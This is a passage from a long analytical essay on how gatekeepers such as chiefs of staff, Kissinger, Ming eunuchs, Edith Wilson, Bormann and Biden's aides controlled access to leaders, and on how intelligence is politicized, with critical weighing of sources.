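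After Reagan won the 1980 election, a memo divided the top jobs between Edwin Meese and James Baker. Meese got policy, both foreign and domestic. Baker got the title of chief of staff and control of White House hiring, the president's schedule and appointments, and all the paper going in and out. Pfiffner concludes that Baker had the advantage in the administration's policy debates, even though Meese had seemed to get a much better deal. He argues that with a president as detached as Reagan, the process often determined the policy.

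Baker still had to share access to Reagan with Meese and a third aide, Michael Deaver. Their rivalry meant that Reagan heard conflicting views. Richard Darman, then staff secretary, thought Reagan learned much more about reality as a result.

When Donald Regan became chief of staff in 1985, he took control of President Reagan's visitors, schedule, paperwork and phone calls, and surrounded himself with people who didn't argue with him. Reagan's friends had to speak publicly to reach the president, according to Cohen and Walcott. Regan had few strong policy preferences and took this as proof that he was serving only the president's goals. But Reagan seldom looked for alternatives, so an aide who only reinforced his views left him badly informed. An adviser can share a leader's goals and still be a poor source of information.

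The Tower Commission investigated the administration's secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. It didn't find that Regan had taken part in the scandal or the cover-up, but it blamed him for the chaos that followed disclosure. He had claimed control over the staff and attended almost all the meetings on Iran. Baker, who had reason to think well of his own earlier system, later argued that it might have prevented the mistake. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, had always wanted to see Reagan alone, but Reagan used to tell his staff about those conversations, and they could ask whether he really wanted to go ahead.

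Pfiffner's rule is based on a few cases, and control of access was only part of the reason each man's career ended. Adams lasted more than five years and Haldeman four, while chiefs of staff since 1969 have averaged about two. Tight control may therefore keep a president satisfied for years, even while it makes enemies or keeps bad news out.

Staff can also outweigh a Cabinet member who still has access to the president. Brookings' *Cabinet secretaries versus the White House staff* describes how Obama told his attorney general, Eric Holder, to decide how to prosecute terrorism suspects on legal grounds alone. Holder chose to try some of the men accused over the September 11 attacks in a criminal court in New York. After an uproar in Congress, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, and others convinced the president that the political damage mattered more than Holder's judgement. Obama had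 heard both sides, and members of Congress were threatening to legislate, so he might have backed down without Emanuel's urging.

### Ford's spokes of the wheel

Ford became president when Nixon resigned in August 1974 and at first refused to have a chief of staff. In his "spokes of the wheel" arrangement, five or six advisers of equal standing reported directly to him. Whipple calls it a disaster. Ford soon decided that his broader duties were suffering and asked Donald Rumsfeld to take charge. Rumsfeld agreed only if he had a chief of staff's authority, although his official title was staff coordinator. Pfiffner says Ford took a year to make this change, but Cohen and Walcott date Rumsfeld's start to 1974, which would mean the experiment lasted a few months at most. Carter tried a similar arrangement for more than two years before giving it up.

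Ford later said that a president needs "a filter", someone he trusts completely, and that he couldn't imagine one managing without an effective chief of staff. His view carries some weight because he had worked both without a filter and with one. These accounts describe an overloaded president, but none identifies a particular decision he got wrong because too many people could reach him.

Under Obama, the White House correspondence office reported receiving 100,000 emails, 10,000 letters, 3,000 phone calls and 1,000 faxes a day. Staff, interns and volunteers marked several hundred messages as possible samples, and the office's director chose ten letters for Obama to read that evening. Brown said they readily included critical ones. If they had left those out, Obama couldn't have made up for it by reading everything himself. Without someone's selection, he would have seen only whatever happened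 to reach the top of the pile.

An open door also favours people who can catch the president alone. Baker warned of "oh-by-the-way decisions", which a president makes when someone pulls him aside at the end of a meeting, before anyone has checked the facts or asked who might object. Reagan's staff worried that he was too easily influenced by the last person he had seen. The military order that Cheney took to lunch in November 2001 bypassed the staff in much the same way. A president who dismisses the gatekeeper may therefore give power to the boldest visitor instead of regaining it.

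Filtering also lets a leader follow disagreements. Jones used his routing list to choose what Nixon and Ford saw, but it also brought them criticism that a proposal's writers would have preferred to leave out. Defenders of a strong staff system mostly have this benefit in mind, and they would agree that Regan's version failed to provide it.

### Kissinger's committees

In Bush's White House, some national security papers bypassed the staff secretary and went to the president through his national security adviser, the aide who coordinates foreign and defence policy. Henry Kissinger made the job far more powerful after he took it under Nixon in January 1969.

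On 27 December 1968, before they took office, Kissinger sent Nixon a plan to use the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign and defence officials, with regular meetings, written options and written decisions. He complained that Lyndon Johnson and his main advisers settled matters over a weekly lunch with no formal agenda, often without having read enough, and that the departments were frequently unsure afterwards what the group had decided. The plan appears in the State Department's documentary volume *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*.

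The plan gave the adviser a part in every stage before the president decided. He would set the Council's agenda, at the president's direction and in consultation with the secretary of state. He would also chair a Review Group, which would check that each paper deserved the Council's attention, covered the relevant alternatives and was accurate before the Council saw it. If an issue didn't seem to need the president, the group would pass it to a committee of deputies. The departments would receive orders to study particular problems through a new series of memoranda.

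Kissinger could therefore influence what the government investigated, which questions reached Nixon and what the options were. He came close to having both the prosecutor's power to choose what to investigate and the school official's power to choose what to propose, except that Nixon could always ask for something else.

As a safeguard, Kissinger wrote in the plan that papers should offer a wide range of workable options, not extreme "straw men" set beside the author's preferred option. In his memoir *White House Years* he joked that the classic example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender, which leaves the president no real choice. This rule helps, but someone still has to judge which options are workable, and under the plan Kissinger's own staff would combine the departments' papers and sharpen the options. His staff could also prepare early studies of controversial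 subjects for him and Nixon without alarming the departments.

Nixon approved the plan within days. The Nixon Foundation describes the directive that followed in January as giving Kissinger sole authority over the Council's direction, which goes further than his own wording. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the same documentary volume presents the system as a way to concentrate decisions in Nixon's hands. Nixon and his aides believed they were fighting the State and Defense Departments for control of foreign policy. Both descriptions can be right, since Nixon may have gained control over the departments while becoming more dependent on Kissinger to manage them.

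Some of the most important business went around the new committees too. Kissinger used back channels, private lines of communication that bypassed the responsible officials. He negotiated with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and in July 1971 he flew secretly to Beijing to prepare Nixon's opening to China. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the arms control talks with the Soviet Union, learned only in May 1971 that Kissinger had been negotiating on the same subject. Secrecy made leaks less likely, but it also meant that Nixon couldn't hear objections from an idea's "natural enemies", because they didn't know he was considering it.

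### The yeoman who copied the papers

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, found another way to learn what the White House was doing. They had a liaison office at the National Security Council, where a Navy clerk, Yeoman Charles Radford, started work in September 1970. Radford copied or stole a huge number of documents, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On trips with Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, he went through Kissinger's briefcase and kept carbon copies that were supposed to be burned. He gave the papers to the admirals who ran the liaison office, first Rembrandt Robinson and then Robert Welander, and they passed them to the Joint Chiefs.

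The White House discovered the operation in December 1971 while investigating leaks to the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson. On 21 December the attorney general, John Mitchell, warned Nixon that a prosecution or a public confrontation would set the Joint Chiefs against him. Mitchell advised him to "paper this thing over" and move the liaison office out of the National Security Council and back to the Pentagon. Fox News' *The men who spied on Nixon* quotes another taped conversation, in which Mitchell compared the operation to someone coming in and robbing Nixon's desk. The White House had Radford's phone tapped and eventually moved him and Welander to remote posts. The affair stayed secret until January 1974.

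More of Nixon's reasoning came out in February 2026, when the *New York Times* published an article by the journalist James Rosen. In *The Secret History of the Deep State*, Rosen describes how Watergate prosecutors questioned Nixon under oath for 11 hours in June 1975 and met a week later to bury the transcript. Seven pages about the spying had remained sealed. In an extract that Romano (2026) reproduces, Nixon says he couldn't prosecute Radford, a junior clerk, because Radford knew about the secret exchanges over Vietnam and China and might "blow the whole thing".

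The chiefs' motives are harder to establish. According to Komisar's summary of Rosen's account in *Do you think “It can’t happen here”?* (2026), Nixon and Kissinger had deliberately shut the chiefs out of major decisions, and the chiefs used the papers to resist policies they opposed. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, maintained that he had already been briefed on the contents of the papers he saw from one of the trips. If so, the spying may have gained him less than its scale suggests. These accounts give little evidence of which decisions, if any, it changed.

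Kissinger was also vulnerable because he and Haig had used Moorer's own communications for their back channels, and they now feared that the military had read their messages. Someone who bypasses the normal channels has to use another one, and whoever runs it may learn everything. Both men wanted Nixon to dismiss Moorer. Kissinger controlled the flow of paper more thoroughly than any adviser before him, but Nixon called Moorer "too good a man" and kept him.

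### A letter on Trump's desk

The journalist Bob Woodward reports a more direct method in *Fear* (2018). He writes that in September 2017 Gary Cohn, President Donald Trump's chief economic adviser, took a draft letter from Trump's desk so that Trump wouldn't sign it. The letter would have begun withdrawing the United States from its trade agreement with South Korea. In Woodward's account, Trump didn't notice it was gone, and the staff secretary, Rob Porter, also worked to stop such drafts.

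Trump denied that anyone had taken papers from his desk. Cohn said Woodward's book didn't accurately portray his experience in the White House, but his statement didn't mention the letter. The letter printed in the book is good evidence that a draft existed, but it doesn't establish who removed it or whether Trump was about to sign it. Woodward relied on interviews with people he agreed not to name as sources, so readers can't check who told him.

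If the story is true, Cohn had power over what happened that day, but it is less clear whether he changed the policy. Trump could have asked for another copy at any time, and he later renegotiated the agreement, signing a revised version in September 2018. Perhaps the delay gave others a chance to persuade him, or perhaps he was less determined to withdraw than Cohn feared.

Trump's way of working made such an episode more plausible. During his first months in office, Cohen and Walcott report, more than a dozen staff could walk into the Oval Office without asking or telling the chief of staff. John Kelly, who took over as chief in summer 2017, tried to restore the usual controls, but Trump resisted and Kelly failed. Under Jones's system, the letter's critics would have received a copy and a deadline for comments. An aide who wants to stop a paper has more reason to take it from the leader's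 desk when papers can get there without review.

### The private office in London

British ministers mostly inherit their gatekeepers. Each has a private office of career civil servants who manage the diary, sort the papers that go home in the minister's red box, sit in on meetings and usually listen to official phone calls. They stay when the minister leaves, so they can warn the next one about the department's past mistakes. A new president's aides, by contrast, often arrive together and have to learn the work. But the civil servants' careers depend more on the civil service than on any one minister.

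Richard Crossman, who became housing minister in 1964, wrote in *The Diaries of a Cabinet Minister* that he felt his private office was there partly to make sure he behaved as the department expected. His private secretary explained that if Crossman moved a letter from his in-tray to his out-tray without writing on it, officials would deal with it and he need never see it again. This was very convenient, but it also meant that the department's preference took effect whenever he was too busy to decide. Officials controlled the default, much as Oregon's law did for its voters, but Crossman could change the result by writing on the letter.

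The prime minister also has a private office and relies on the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. The cabinet secretary helps plan the agenda for cabinet meetings, advises the prime minister on how to handle them, and is responsible for the minutes. Because the cabinet seldom votes, departments rely on the minutes to learn what it decided. This gives the cabinet secretary some discretion when a vague conclusion has to be turned into an instruction. However, ministers attend the meetings and can object to minutes they think are wrong. Their own departments also supply them with facts, so the prime minister's staff would find it hard to monopolise information as Regan could.

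A career official can become very close to a leader. Charles Powell joined Margaret Thatcher's private office in 1984 to handle foreign affairs, and she kept him for the rest of her time as prime minister despite the Foreign Office's attempts to move him on. Percy Cradock, her foreign policy adviser, wrote that it was sometimes hard to tell where Thatcher ended and Powell began. That could mean that Powell shaped her views, or equally that he understood and shared them. In the second case, he may have had a lot of influence over the Foreign Office but little over her.

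### Washington in late 2026

Days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, Trump announced that Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff, would replace Susie Wiles as chief of staff from 9 November. Whisnant (2026) reports in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that Wiles is moving to Trump's political operation.

*Inside Stephen Miller's Frenetic First Week as White House Chief of Staff* (McGraw, Wegmann and Leary, 2026) reports that Miller has told associates he won't limit access to Trump or filter the ideas that people pitch to the president. Ford thought this gatekeeping was an indispensable part of the job. Aides have long compared the Oval Office under Trump to Grand Central Terminal, and advisers will continue to come and go.

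Miller seems to want more control over the departments. Raw Story's *Stephen Miller shake-up exposes Susie Wiles’ ‘absolute control’ over White House* (2026) describes a memo from his first days that makes sweeping changes to how Cabinet officials communicate with and answer to the White House. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *How Stephen Miller Learned to Bend the Bureaucracy* (2026), says he has spent more than a decade building influence with Trump and studying how government works in order to bend the bureaucracy to his will. Unlike Adams or Regan, he has a strong programme of his own. An open door should make it harder for him to keep rivals' arguments from Trump, but those rivals will need his goodwill for much of their other business. These reports cover only his first month and rely partly on unnamed associates, so they are better evidence of his intentions than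 of how the system works.

Marco Rubio controls the other main route to Trump. Trump formally appointed him national security adviser on 22 September 2026, while keeping him as secretary of state. Only Kissinger had previously held both posts at once (Martinez, 2026, *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*). In June, Geo News reported that staff changes at the National Security Council could give Rubio tighter day-to-day control of its policymaking (*White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, 2026).

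Making one person both national security adviser and secretary of state reduces the friction between the White House and the State Department that marked Nixon's first term, but it also puts the head of one department in charge of coordinating advice from all of them. Pfiffner argues that Cabinet members are rivals and won't accept coordination by one of their own. The defence secretary might reasonably wonder how such an official would handle a paper critical of the State Department. Kissinger held both posts from 1973 until 1975, when Ford kept him as secretary of state and made his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser.

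## When have gatekeepers ruled in a leader's name?

Kissinger controlled much of what Nixon read, but Nixon could still ask for other material and overrule him, as he did when he kept Moorer against Kissinger's wishes. A few leaders have been too ill, too young or too uninterested to do either, and someone close to them began giving orders in their name. Historians remember these cases because they ended in scandal or disaster, so they are better evidence of how such rule works than of how often it happens.

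### The emperor's red ink

In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, founder of China's Ming dynasty, abolished the post of chancellor so that no minister could rival him. The ministries then reported to him alone. Over eight days in 1384 he had to deal with 1,660 memorials, the written reports and requests that officials sent to the throne.

Later emperors had grand secretaries, scholars of fairly modest official rank, read each memorial and attach a slip with a suggested reply. The emperor then answered in red ink, which was reserved for him. By the middle of the fifteenth century, emperors usually wrote a few replies themselves and left eunuchs in a palace office, the Directorate of Ceremonial, to copy the rest from the slips.

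Officials outside the palace saw only the red writing. They couldn't tell whether the emperor had read the memorial or whether a eunuch had changed the reply. The grand secretary who wrote the slip might notice a change, but he seldom met the emperor, and his complaint would go through the same eunuchs. (The next dynasty let chosen officials send the emperor sealed reports that avoided this route.)

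The arrangement could work well when the people at the two stages cooperated. The Wanli Emperor came to the throne as a child in 1572, and for ten years the senior grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, governed with the chief eunuch, Feng Bao, and the emperor's mother. Zhang died in 1582, and by early 1583 the emperor, now an adult, had turned against Feng and sent him to Nanjing.

Wei Zhongxian gained control of both stages. The Tianqi Emperor was 14 when he took the throne in 1620, had little education and preferred carpentry to government. Wei, a eunuch in his fifties, was allied with Madame Ke, the emperor's former wet nurse. According to the dynasty's official history, Wei brought papers to the emperor when the emperor was busy with his tools, and the emperor would say that he already knew about the matter and that Wei and his associates should handle it. The same history describes Wei as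 illiterate, so he needed colleagues to read the papers to him.

In 1624 Yang Lian, an official whose job included criticising the government, submitted a memorial accusing Wei of 24 crimes. The emperor told the head of the Directorate, an ally of Wei's, to read it aloud. The official history says this man skipped the most damaging passages, and the emperor rebuked Yang. Ye Xianggao, the senior grand secretary, had tried to shield Wei's critics. He resigned that year, and men friendly to Wei took over the drafting. Wei also ran one of the emperor's secret police forces and sent edicts to another, the Embroidered Uniform Guard. Yang and his colleague Zuo Guangdou died in the Guard's prison in 1625.

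The emperor died in September 1627, aged 21. His half-brother, who owed Wei nothing, succeeded him and soon banished Wei. Wei killed himself that December, on the road south of Beijing.

Scholars finished the official history more than a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Ming, and relied heavily on writers who admired Wei's victims. Liu Ruoyu, a eunuch from Wei's circle, wrote the fullest inside account in prison while trying to clear his own name. All of them had reason to blame Wei for as much as possible, and blaming a eunuch was also a safe way to explain an emperor's failures. The scenes with the carpentry tools and the shortened memorial took place in private and may be invented. The purges, the deaths in prison and the shrines that officials built to Wei while he was alive are much better documented, but they don't establish how much the emperor knew and approved of.

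### Wilson's sickroom

On 2 October 1919 President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke that paralysed his left side. For weeks he saw hardly anyone except his wife Edith, his doctor Cary Grayson and his nurses. In public bulletins, Grayson reported nervous exhaustion and didn't mention a stroke. Edith Wilson read the papers sent to her husband, chose which to show him and came back with his answers, often in her own handwriting.

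In a memoir published in 1938, Edith Wilson called her role a "stewardship" and denied ever making a decision about public affairs. She said she had decided only "what was important and what was not", and when to present matters to her husband. She meant this as a defence, but it describes a gatekeeper's power well. Her admission is also better evidence than Washington gossip. Her claim that the answers were always Wilson's own is much harder to accept on her word, because almost nobody else was in the room.

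A lot of business stalled. By one count, 28 bills became law without Wilson's signature because he didn't act on them within the ten days the Constitution allows. Cabinet posts and embassies stayed vacant. Viscount Grey, Britain's special ambassador, waited about three months and went home without seeing the president. Edward House, once Wilson's closest adviser, wrote twice in November suggesting how to get the Treaty of Versailles through the Senate with the changes Republicans wanted. He got no answer, and historians doubt that Wilson saw the letters. The Senate rejected the treaty that month and again in March 1920.

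Edith Wilson probably didn't cause that defeat. Her husband had opposed the Republicans' changes before his stroke, and Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, saw him twice in November and argued for compromise. She wrote that she had begged him to accept the changes too, and that he refused. The stroke may have made him more stubborn, but he would still have been making the decision himself.

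Other people kept parts of the government going. Wilson's secretary, Joseph Tumulty, drafted a veto of the law enforcing Prohibition, and it went to Congress in Wilson's name on 27 October. Congress quickly overrode it. Cabinet members ran their own departments, and the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, called them together without the president. Lansing had also asked whether Wilson was still able to serve. Grayson told the Cabinet that Wilson's mind was clear and refused to certify a disability. The Constitution then had no procedure for settling the question, and the vice president, Thomas Marshall, didn't want to press it.

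On 5 December Hitchcock and a Republican senator, Albert Fall, visited the sickroom, officially to discuss Mexico. Blankets covered Wilson's paralysed arm, and he had papers within reach of the good one. He talked well, and Fall came out saying the president's mind was sound. Wilson's wife and doctor had prepared the visit, and it lasted less than an hour, but it quietened doubts for a while. In February 1920 Wilson forced Lansing to resign over the Cabinet meetings. He began meeting the Cabinet himself in April, and his term ended the following March.

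### Bormann's notes

Adolf Hitler was well enough to work for most of the Second World War, but he took little interest in ordinary administration. His cabinet last met in February 1938. He disliked paperwork, often gave decisions in conversation, and spent long periods at military headquarters far from Berlin. So his ministers needed intermediaries to get decisions from him and report what he had said.

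Martin Bormann took over the Nazi Party's head office in May 1941, after his superior, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland to try to negotiate peace. Hitler also gave Bormann a minister's powers, which let his office intervene in draft laws and senior appointments. Bormann stayed close to Hitler, wrote down his remarks, including some made over meals, and sent them out as instructions. In April 1943 he became Hitler's official secretary, which gave him a reason to pass on Hitler's wishes about matters well outside the party.

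Hans Lammers, the head of the Reich Chancellery, had previously taken ministers' business to Hitler. Bormann gradually took control of Lammers's appointments with Hitler, and by the beginning of 1945 Lammers was complaining to Bormann that he hadn't reported to Hitler for months. A minister who doubted an order from Bormann could ask Hitler, but often needed Bormann to arrange the meeting.

Still, Bormann never controlled all access to Hitler. Armaments minister Albert Speer, propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, SS head Heinrich Himmler and the generals all had their own access, although it varied. In January 1943 Hitler put Bormann, Lammers and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel on a committee to direct the war effort at home. Goebbels, Speer and Hermann Göring worked against it, Hitler gave it little support, and it had faded by the autumn.

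Bormann's best-known success came on 23 April 1945, as Soviet troops closed in on Berlin. Göring, Hitler's named successor, sent a telegram from Bavaria asking whether he should take over and saying he would assume Hitler had lost his freedom of action if no answer came by ten that night. Speer, who was in the bunker, wrote that Bormann presented the telegram as an ultimatum and a betrayal. Hitler stripped Göring of his offices, and the SS arrested him. Hitler killed himself a week later. Bormann's first message to the new head of state, Admiral Karl Dönitz, announced the succession without mentioning that Hitler was dead. Bormann died on 2 May while trying to escape Berlin.

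Much of this portrait comes from Bormann's rivals. After the war, Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg could safely blame him because he had vanished and the court was trying him in his absence. Speer in particular had reason to play down his own record. Office files support the claim that Bormann controlled procedure, but they are weaker evidence that he changed Hitler's mind. On the regime's central crimes, including the persecution and murder of the Jews, Bormann enforced what Hitler already wanted. By the counterfactual test, he had a great deal of power over ministers and probably much less over Hitler. Historians also dispute whether Hitler actually spoke the monologues that Bormann supposedly took down in early 1945.

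### Biden's autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature, and American presidents have used one for decades. In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee accused President Joe Biden's aides of using it to govern in his place. *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) says that senior staff hid Biden's mental and physical decline and carried out some executive actions without his direct authorisation. Three of the 14 former aides the committee called, including Biden's doctor, invoked their constitutional right not to answer.

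The Oversight Committee's most specific findings concern records. According to The Federalist's *Oversight Committee Urges DOJ to Probe and Void Pardons* (2025), the White House kept no proper chain of custody for the papers behind Biden's decisions, he allegedly made some decisions aloud with nothing in writing, and senior officials didn't know who operated the autopen. KTLA quotes the committee's description of a "presidential pardon game of telephone", in which aides relayed what Biden had decided. The pardons for his family came out of a meeting that nobody documented at the time.

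Internal emails give some support to these criticisms. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that on the night of 19 January 2025, less than 14 hours before Biden left office, his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, approved by email the use of the autopen for the family pardons. Four years earlier, the staff secretary had advised Biden to keep signing pardon letters by hand. According to Fox News, Stef Feldman, who was staff secretary by January 2025, repeatedly asked colleagues to clarify the process and in one case asked when Biden had given his approval. Her questions suggest that the paperwork didn't make his approval clear, but also that she was checking it, as her job required.

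The committee went much further and declared autopen actions void unless evidence showed that Biden himself had taken them. But its report contains no concrete evidence that aides enacted a policy without his knowledge (Brown and Cappelletti, 2025, *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*). In its letter to the attorney general, the committee was less certain and called Biden's awareness of the pardons' substance a serious question (Tapper and Grayer, *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are 'void'*). A decision is hard to prove without a record, but presidents do decide things aloud, and the committee didn't interview Biden.

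Biden had already replied in July 2025 that he made every clemency decision himself. Oppenheim (2025), in *'They're liars': Biden blasts Trump, GOP over autopen criticism*, reports that, according to Biden and his aides, he approved the categories and standards for large batches but did not review each person. The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) wrote that no witness could confirm any use of the autopen for clemency or an executive order without Biden's knowledge or authorisation. They also cited a 2005 Justice Department opinion that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix his signature. On that view, validity depends on whether the president gave the direction. The witnesses who defended Biden had worked for him and had their own reputations to protect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than outsiders' would be. The committee's Republican majority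 had just as obvious a motive to discredit him.

If Biden chose only the categories, whoever matched prisoners to them had some authority over individual cases. Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, describes emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the department's pardon office. The emails are good evidence of hasty work, but they don't show that aides invented a decision. Group clemency isn't unusual. The committee's Democrats note that President Trump pardoned more than 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and that he said going through the cases individually would be "very, very cumbersome".

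Trump announced in November 2025 that he was cancelling the actions Biden had signed by autopen. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions* welcomed this as accountability. In March 2026 a source told CBS News that federal prosecutors had dropped a criminal investigation into the autopen's use because they couldn't find a legal basis for it (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). The US attorney in Washington, Jeanine Pirro, responded that she could not comment on "ongoing investigations". FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) treats her response as a sign that the case remained open. CNN (2026) found little recent activity but continuing interest at the Justice Department.

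In July 2026 a reporter asked Trump about the autopen and Biden's pardon of Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. Trump said he respected the pardon (Bryant, 2026, *Trump Says He 'Respects' Biden's Anthony Fauci Pardon*). That answer is hard to reconcile with treating every autopen pardon as void. None of this coverage reports a charge against an aide or a court ruling that cancelled a pardon.

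### Conditions for rule in another's name

| Gatekeeper | Principal's capacity | Other channels | Who could verify an order | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Zhongxian | Healthy, but young and uninterested | Few that avoided the eunuchs | In practice, only the emperor | The emperor died, and his successor banished Wei |
| Edith Wilson, with Grayson | Severely ill, recovering partly | Almost none at first, more from November | Wilson, and the few people allowed in | Wilson resumed some work, then his term ended |
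| Martin Bormann | Able to work, but often remote and later in poor health | Several rivals and the generals | Hitler, often by an appointment through Bormann | Hitler's suicide and Germany's defeat |
| Biden's aides (alleged) | Disputed | Many aides, Cabinet members and outsiders | Biden, who says the decisions were his | His term ended, and the dispute continues |

A gatekeeper can rule in the name of a leader who isn't incapacitated. The Tianqi Emperor and Hitler could both have asked more questions, but they didn't care to in the areas that Wei and Bormann took over. A leader's absence isn't enough to give a gatekeeper control, either. The Wanli Emperor, who had removed Feng Bao, avoided court audiences for most of his last three decades and left many memorials unanswered and offices unfilled. No eunuch gained anything like Wei's control in those years, and much of the government stalled,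 as it did under Wilson.

To rule in a leader's name, a gatekeeper has to produce orders that others will obey as the leader's own. Eunuchs routinely wrote in the emperor's red ink, and Hitler routinely made decisions in conversation, so nobody at a distance could tell a false order from a real one. But Edith Wilson's notes were in her own handwriting, and senators openly doubted them. She found it much easier to delay things than to start them.

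When a leader can be reached through only one channel, his absence and false orders in his name are harder to detect. Someone with a separate route to him can see what condition he is in and ask whether he gave an order, but only if the gatekeeper doesn't control that route. Yang Lian's memorial reached the emperor, but one of Wei's allies read it aloud to him, and Fall saw Wilson in a room that Wilson's wife and doctor had arranged.

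Biden's White House seems to have met these conditions only in part, even on the committee's evidence. Poor records made some orders hard to check afterwards. But many people dealt with him directly, and he has since said publicly that he made the decisions himself. His statement isn't conclusive, since he would have reason to say this whether or not it was true.

### Borrowed power

Wei lost everything within three months of his emperor's death, and Bormann outlived Hitler by two days. A living patron could also turn on a gatekeeper. Liu Jin, a eunuch who had dominated the handling of memorials under an earlier Ming emperor, fell in 1510 when another eunuch gained access to the emperor and accused him of plotting a revolt. The emperor had Liu executed. Edith Wilson's authority depended on her husband staying in office, and his term was due to end in March 1921.

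The effects of borrowed power can outlast it. Yang Lian and Zuo Guangdou had been dead for two years when Wei's fall restored their reputations. A pardon issued in a president's name also stays in force after he leaves office, unless a court finds that he never granted it.

Some people who ruled in another's name kept their power, usually because they had resources of their own. In the ninth century, eunuchs who commanded the palace armies of China's Tang dynasty chose several emperors. Pepin the Short, who ran the Frankish kingdom as the king's chief official, had his family's estates and armed followers to support him when he deposed the king in 751 and took the throne. This fits Weber's remark that only officials with their own wealth or standing could risk dismissal. Wei also had armed eunuchs inside the palace, but he didn't use them against the new emperor.

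## Who holds the power when intelligence is shaped to fit policy?

In several of the best-documented intelligence disputes, presidents and their officials had much of the influence, because they shaped what the agencies reported. Scholars call this politicization, which means bending intelligence judgements, or their presentation, to suit a policy preference. Intelligence chiefs still seem well placed to gain power over a leader, because they control secrets that a president has little means of checking, much as the Ming eunuchs controlled the emperor's papers.

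### Pressure, selection, omission and anticipation

Officials apply direct pressure when they tell analysts what to conclude, or reward or punish them for their conclusions. Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, argues that this is uncommon and often fails, because it is so plainly improper that analysts feel entitled to resist. Pillar worked at the CIA for 28 years and was the senior analyst for the Middle East before the Iraq war, so he knows the subject well but also has a reputation to defend.

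Officials can also use analysts' work selectively without pressuring them. The George W. Bush administration picked out scraps of reporting to suggest an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Analysts who disagreed could hardly contradict the president in public, so they appeared to endorse a conclusion they didn't share. When Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, sat behind him, in view of the cameras.

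Analysts themselves may leave out contrary evidence, drop a doubt from the summary or decide not to write an unwelcome paper, often because they anticipate what their superiors want. They can infer this from the president's speeches without being told. Managers ask harder questions about drafts that will annoy the White House, and senior officials tend to praise papers that support current policy.

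John McCone, who ran the CIA under Kennedy, fell out of favour because his agency had judged that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't put missiles in Cuba. A few months later, he sent back a gloomy draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed the more optimistic views of policy officials. They revised it. When the war went badly, he apologised to them.

Pillar thinks anticipation accounts for most politicization. Analysts mostly judge matters of degree, such as how strong an army is or how close two groups are, usually from poor evidence, so a slight preference can change the answer. They can also describe the same evidence as showing that something is true with three exceptions or false with three exceptions, and leave readers with opposite impressions. Because nobody knows what the analysts would have written under a different policy, Pillar concedes that very few cases can be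 proved, but his claim is also hard to refute.

### Why a leader would bother

A president who dislikes an intelligence estimate can ignore it. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, asks why any leader would instead risk a scandal to change one. He argues that leaders need intelligence to persuade other people. When they have publicly committed to a controversial policy, they want the agencies' support, which is especially persuasive because critics can't see the secret evidence behind it. Leaders who haven't yet committed have less reason to interfere and tend to ignore intelligence they dislike.

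Rovner tests this "oversell" model on three pairs of cases, the first of which comes entirely from Lyndon Johnson's presidency. In June 1964 CIA analysts questioned the domino theory, the belief that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would quickly follow. Johnson, who was campaigning as a moderate, let the matter pass. By 1967 he was defending a large and increasingly unpopular war, and his administration pressed the CIA to change its figures. Johnson's personality can't easily explain the difference, since he was president both times.

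The Nixon and Ford administrations both politicized intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces. In 1969 Nixon was committed to Safeguard, a missile-defence system that the Senate came close to rejecting. His defence secretary argued publicly that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. Richard Helms, then head of the CIA, removed a paragraph that cast doubt on this claim from an estimate after one of the secretary's aides objected that it contradicted the secretary's public position. The State Department's analysts put it back as a footnote. Under Ford, the CIA let an outside panel known as Team B challenge its estimates.

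The last pair compares the United States and Britain before the Iraq war. Rovner finds that domestic politics explains these cases better than the organisation of the agencies or the character of the people involved. But six prominent cases can't show how often leaders commit themselves to a contested policy and leave their analysts alone. His model explains why a leader would apply pressure, whereas in Pillar's account analysts may fit their work to policy without it.

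### Two ships or two comrades

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported that torpedo boats were attacking them. North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the ships, the *Maddox*, two days earlier. Hanyok concludes in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that there was no attack on 4 August. He was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and he used 122 intelligence products, most of which no earlier account had drawn on.

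The trouble began when a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted part of a message about North Vietnamese boats and sent an urgent alert that the North Vietnamese were planning an operation against the American patrol. The message didn't mention a target. A Navy post in the Philippines took the same message to be about refuelling, but it gave its report a lower priority, and the report came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing.

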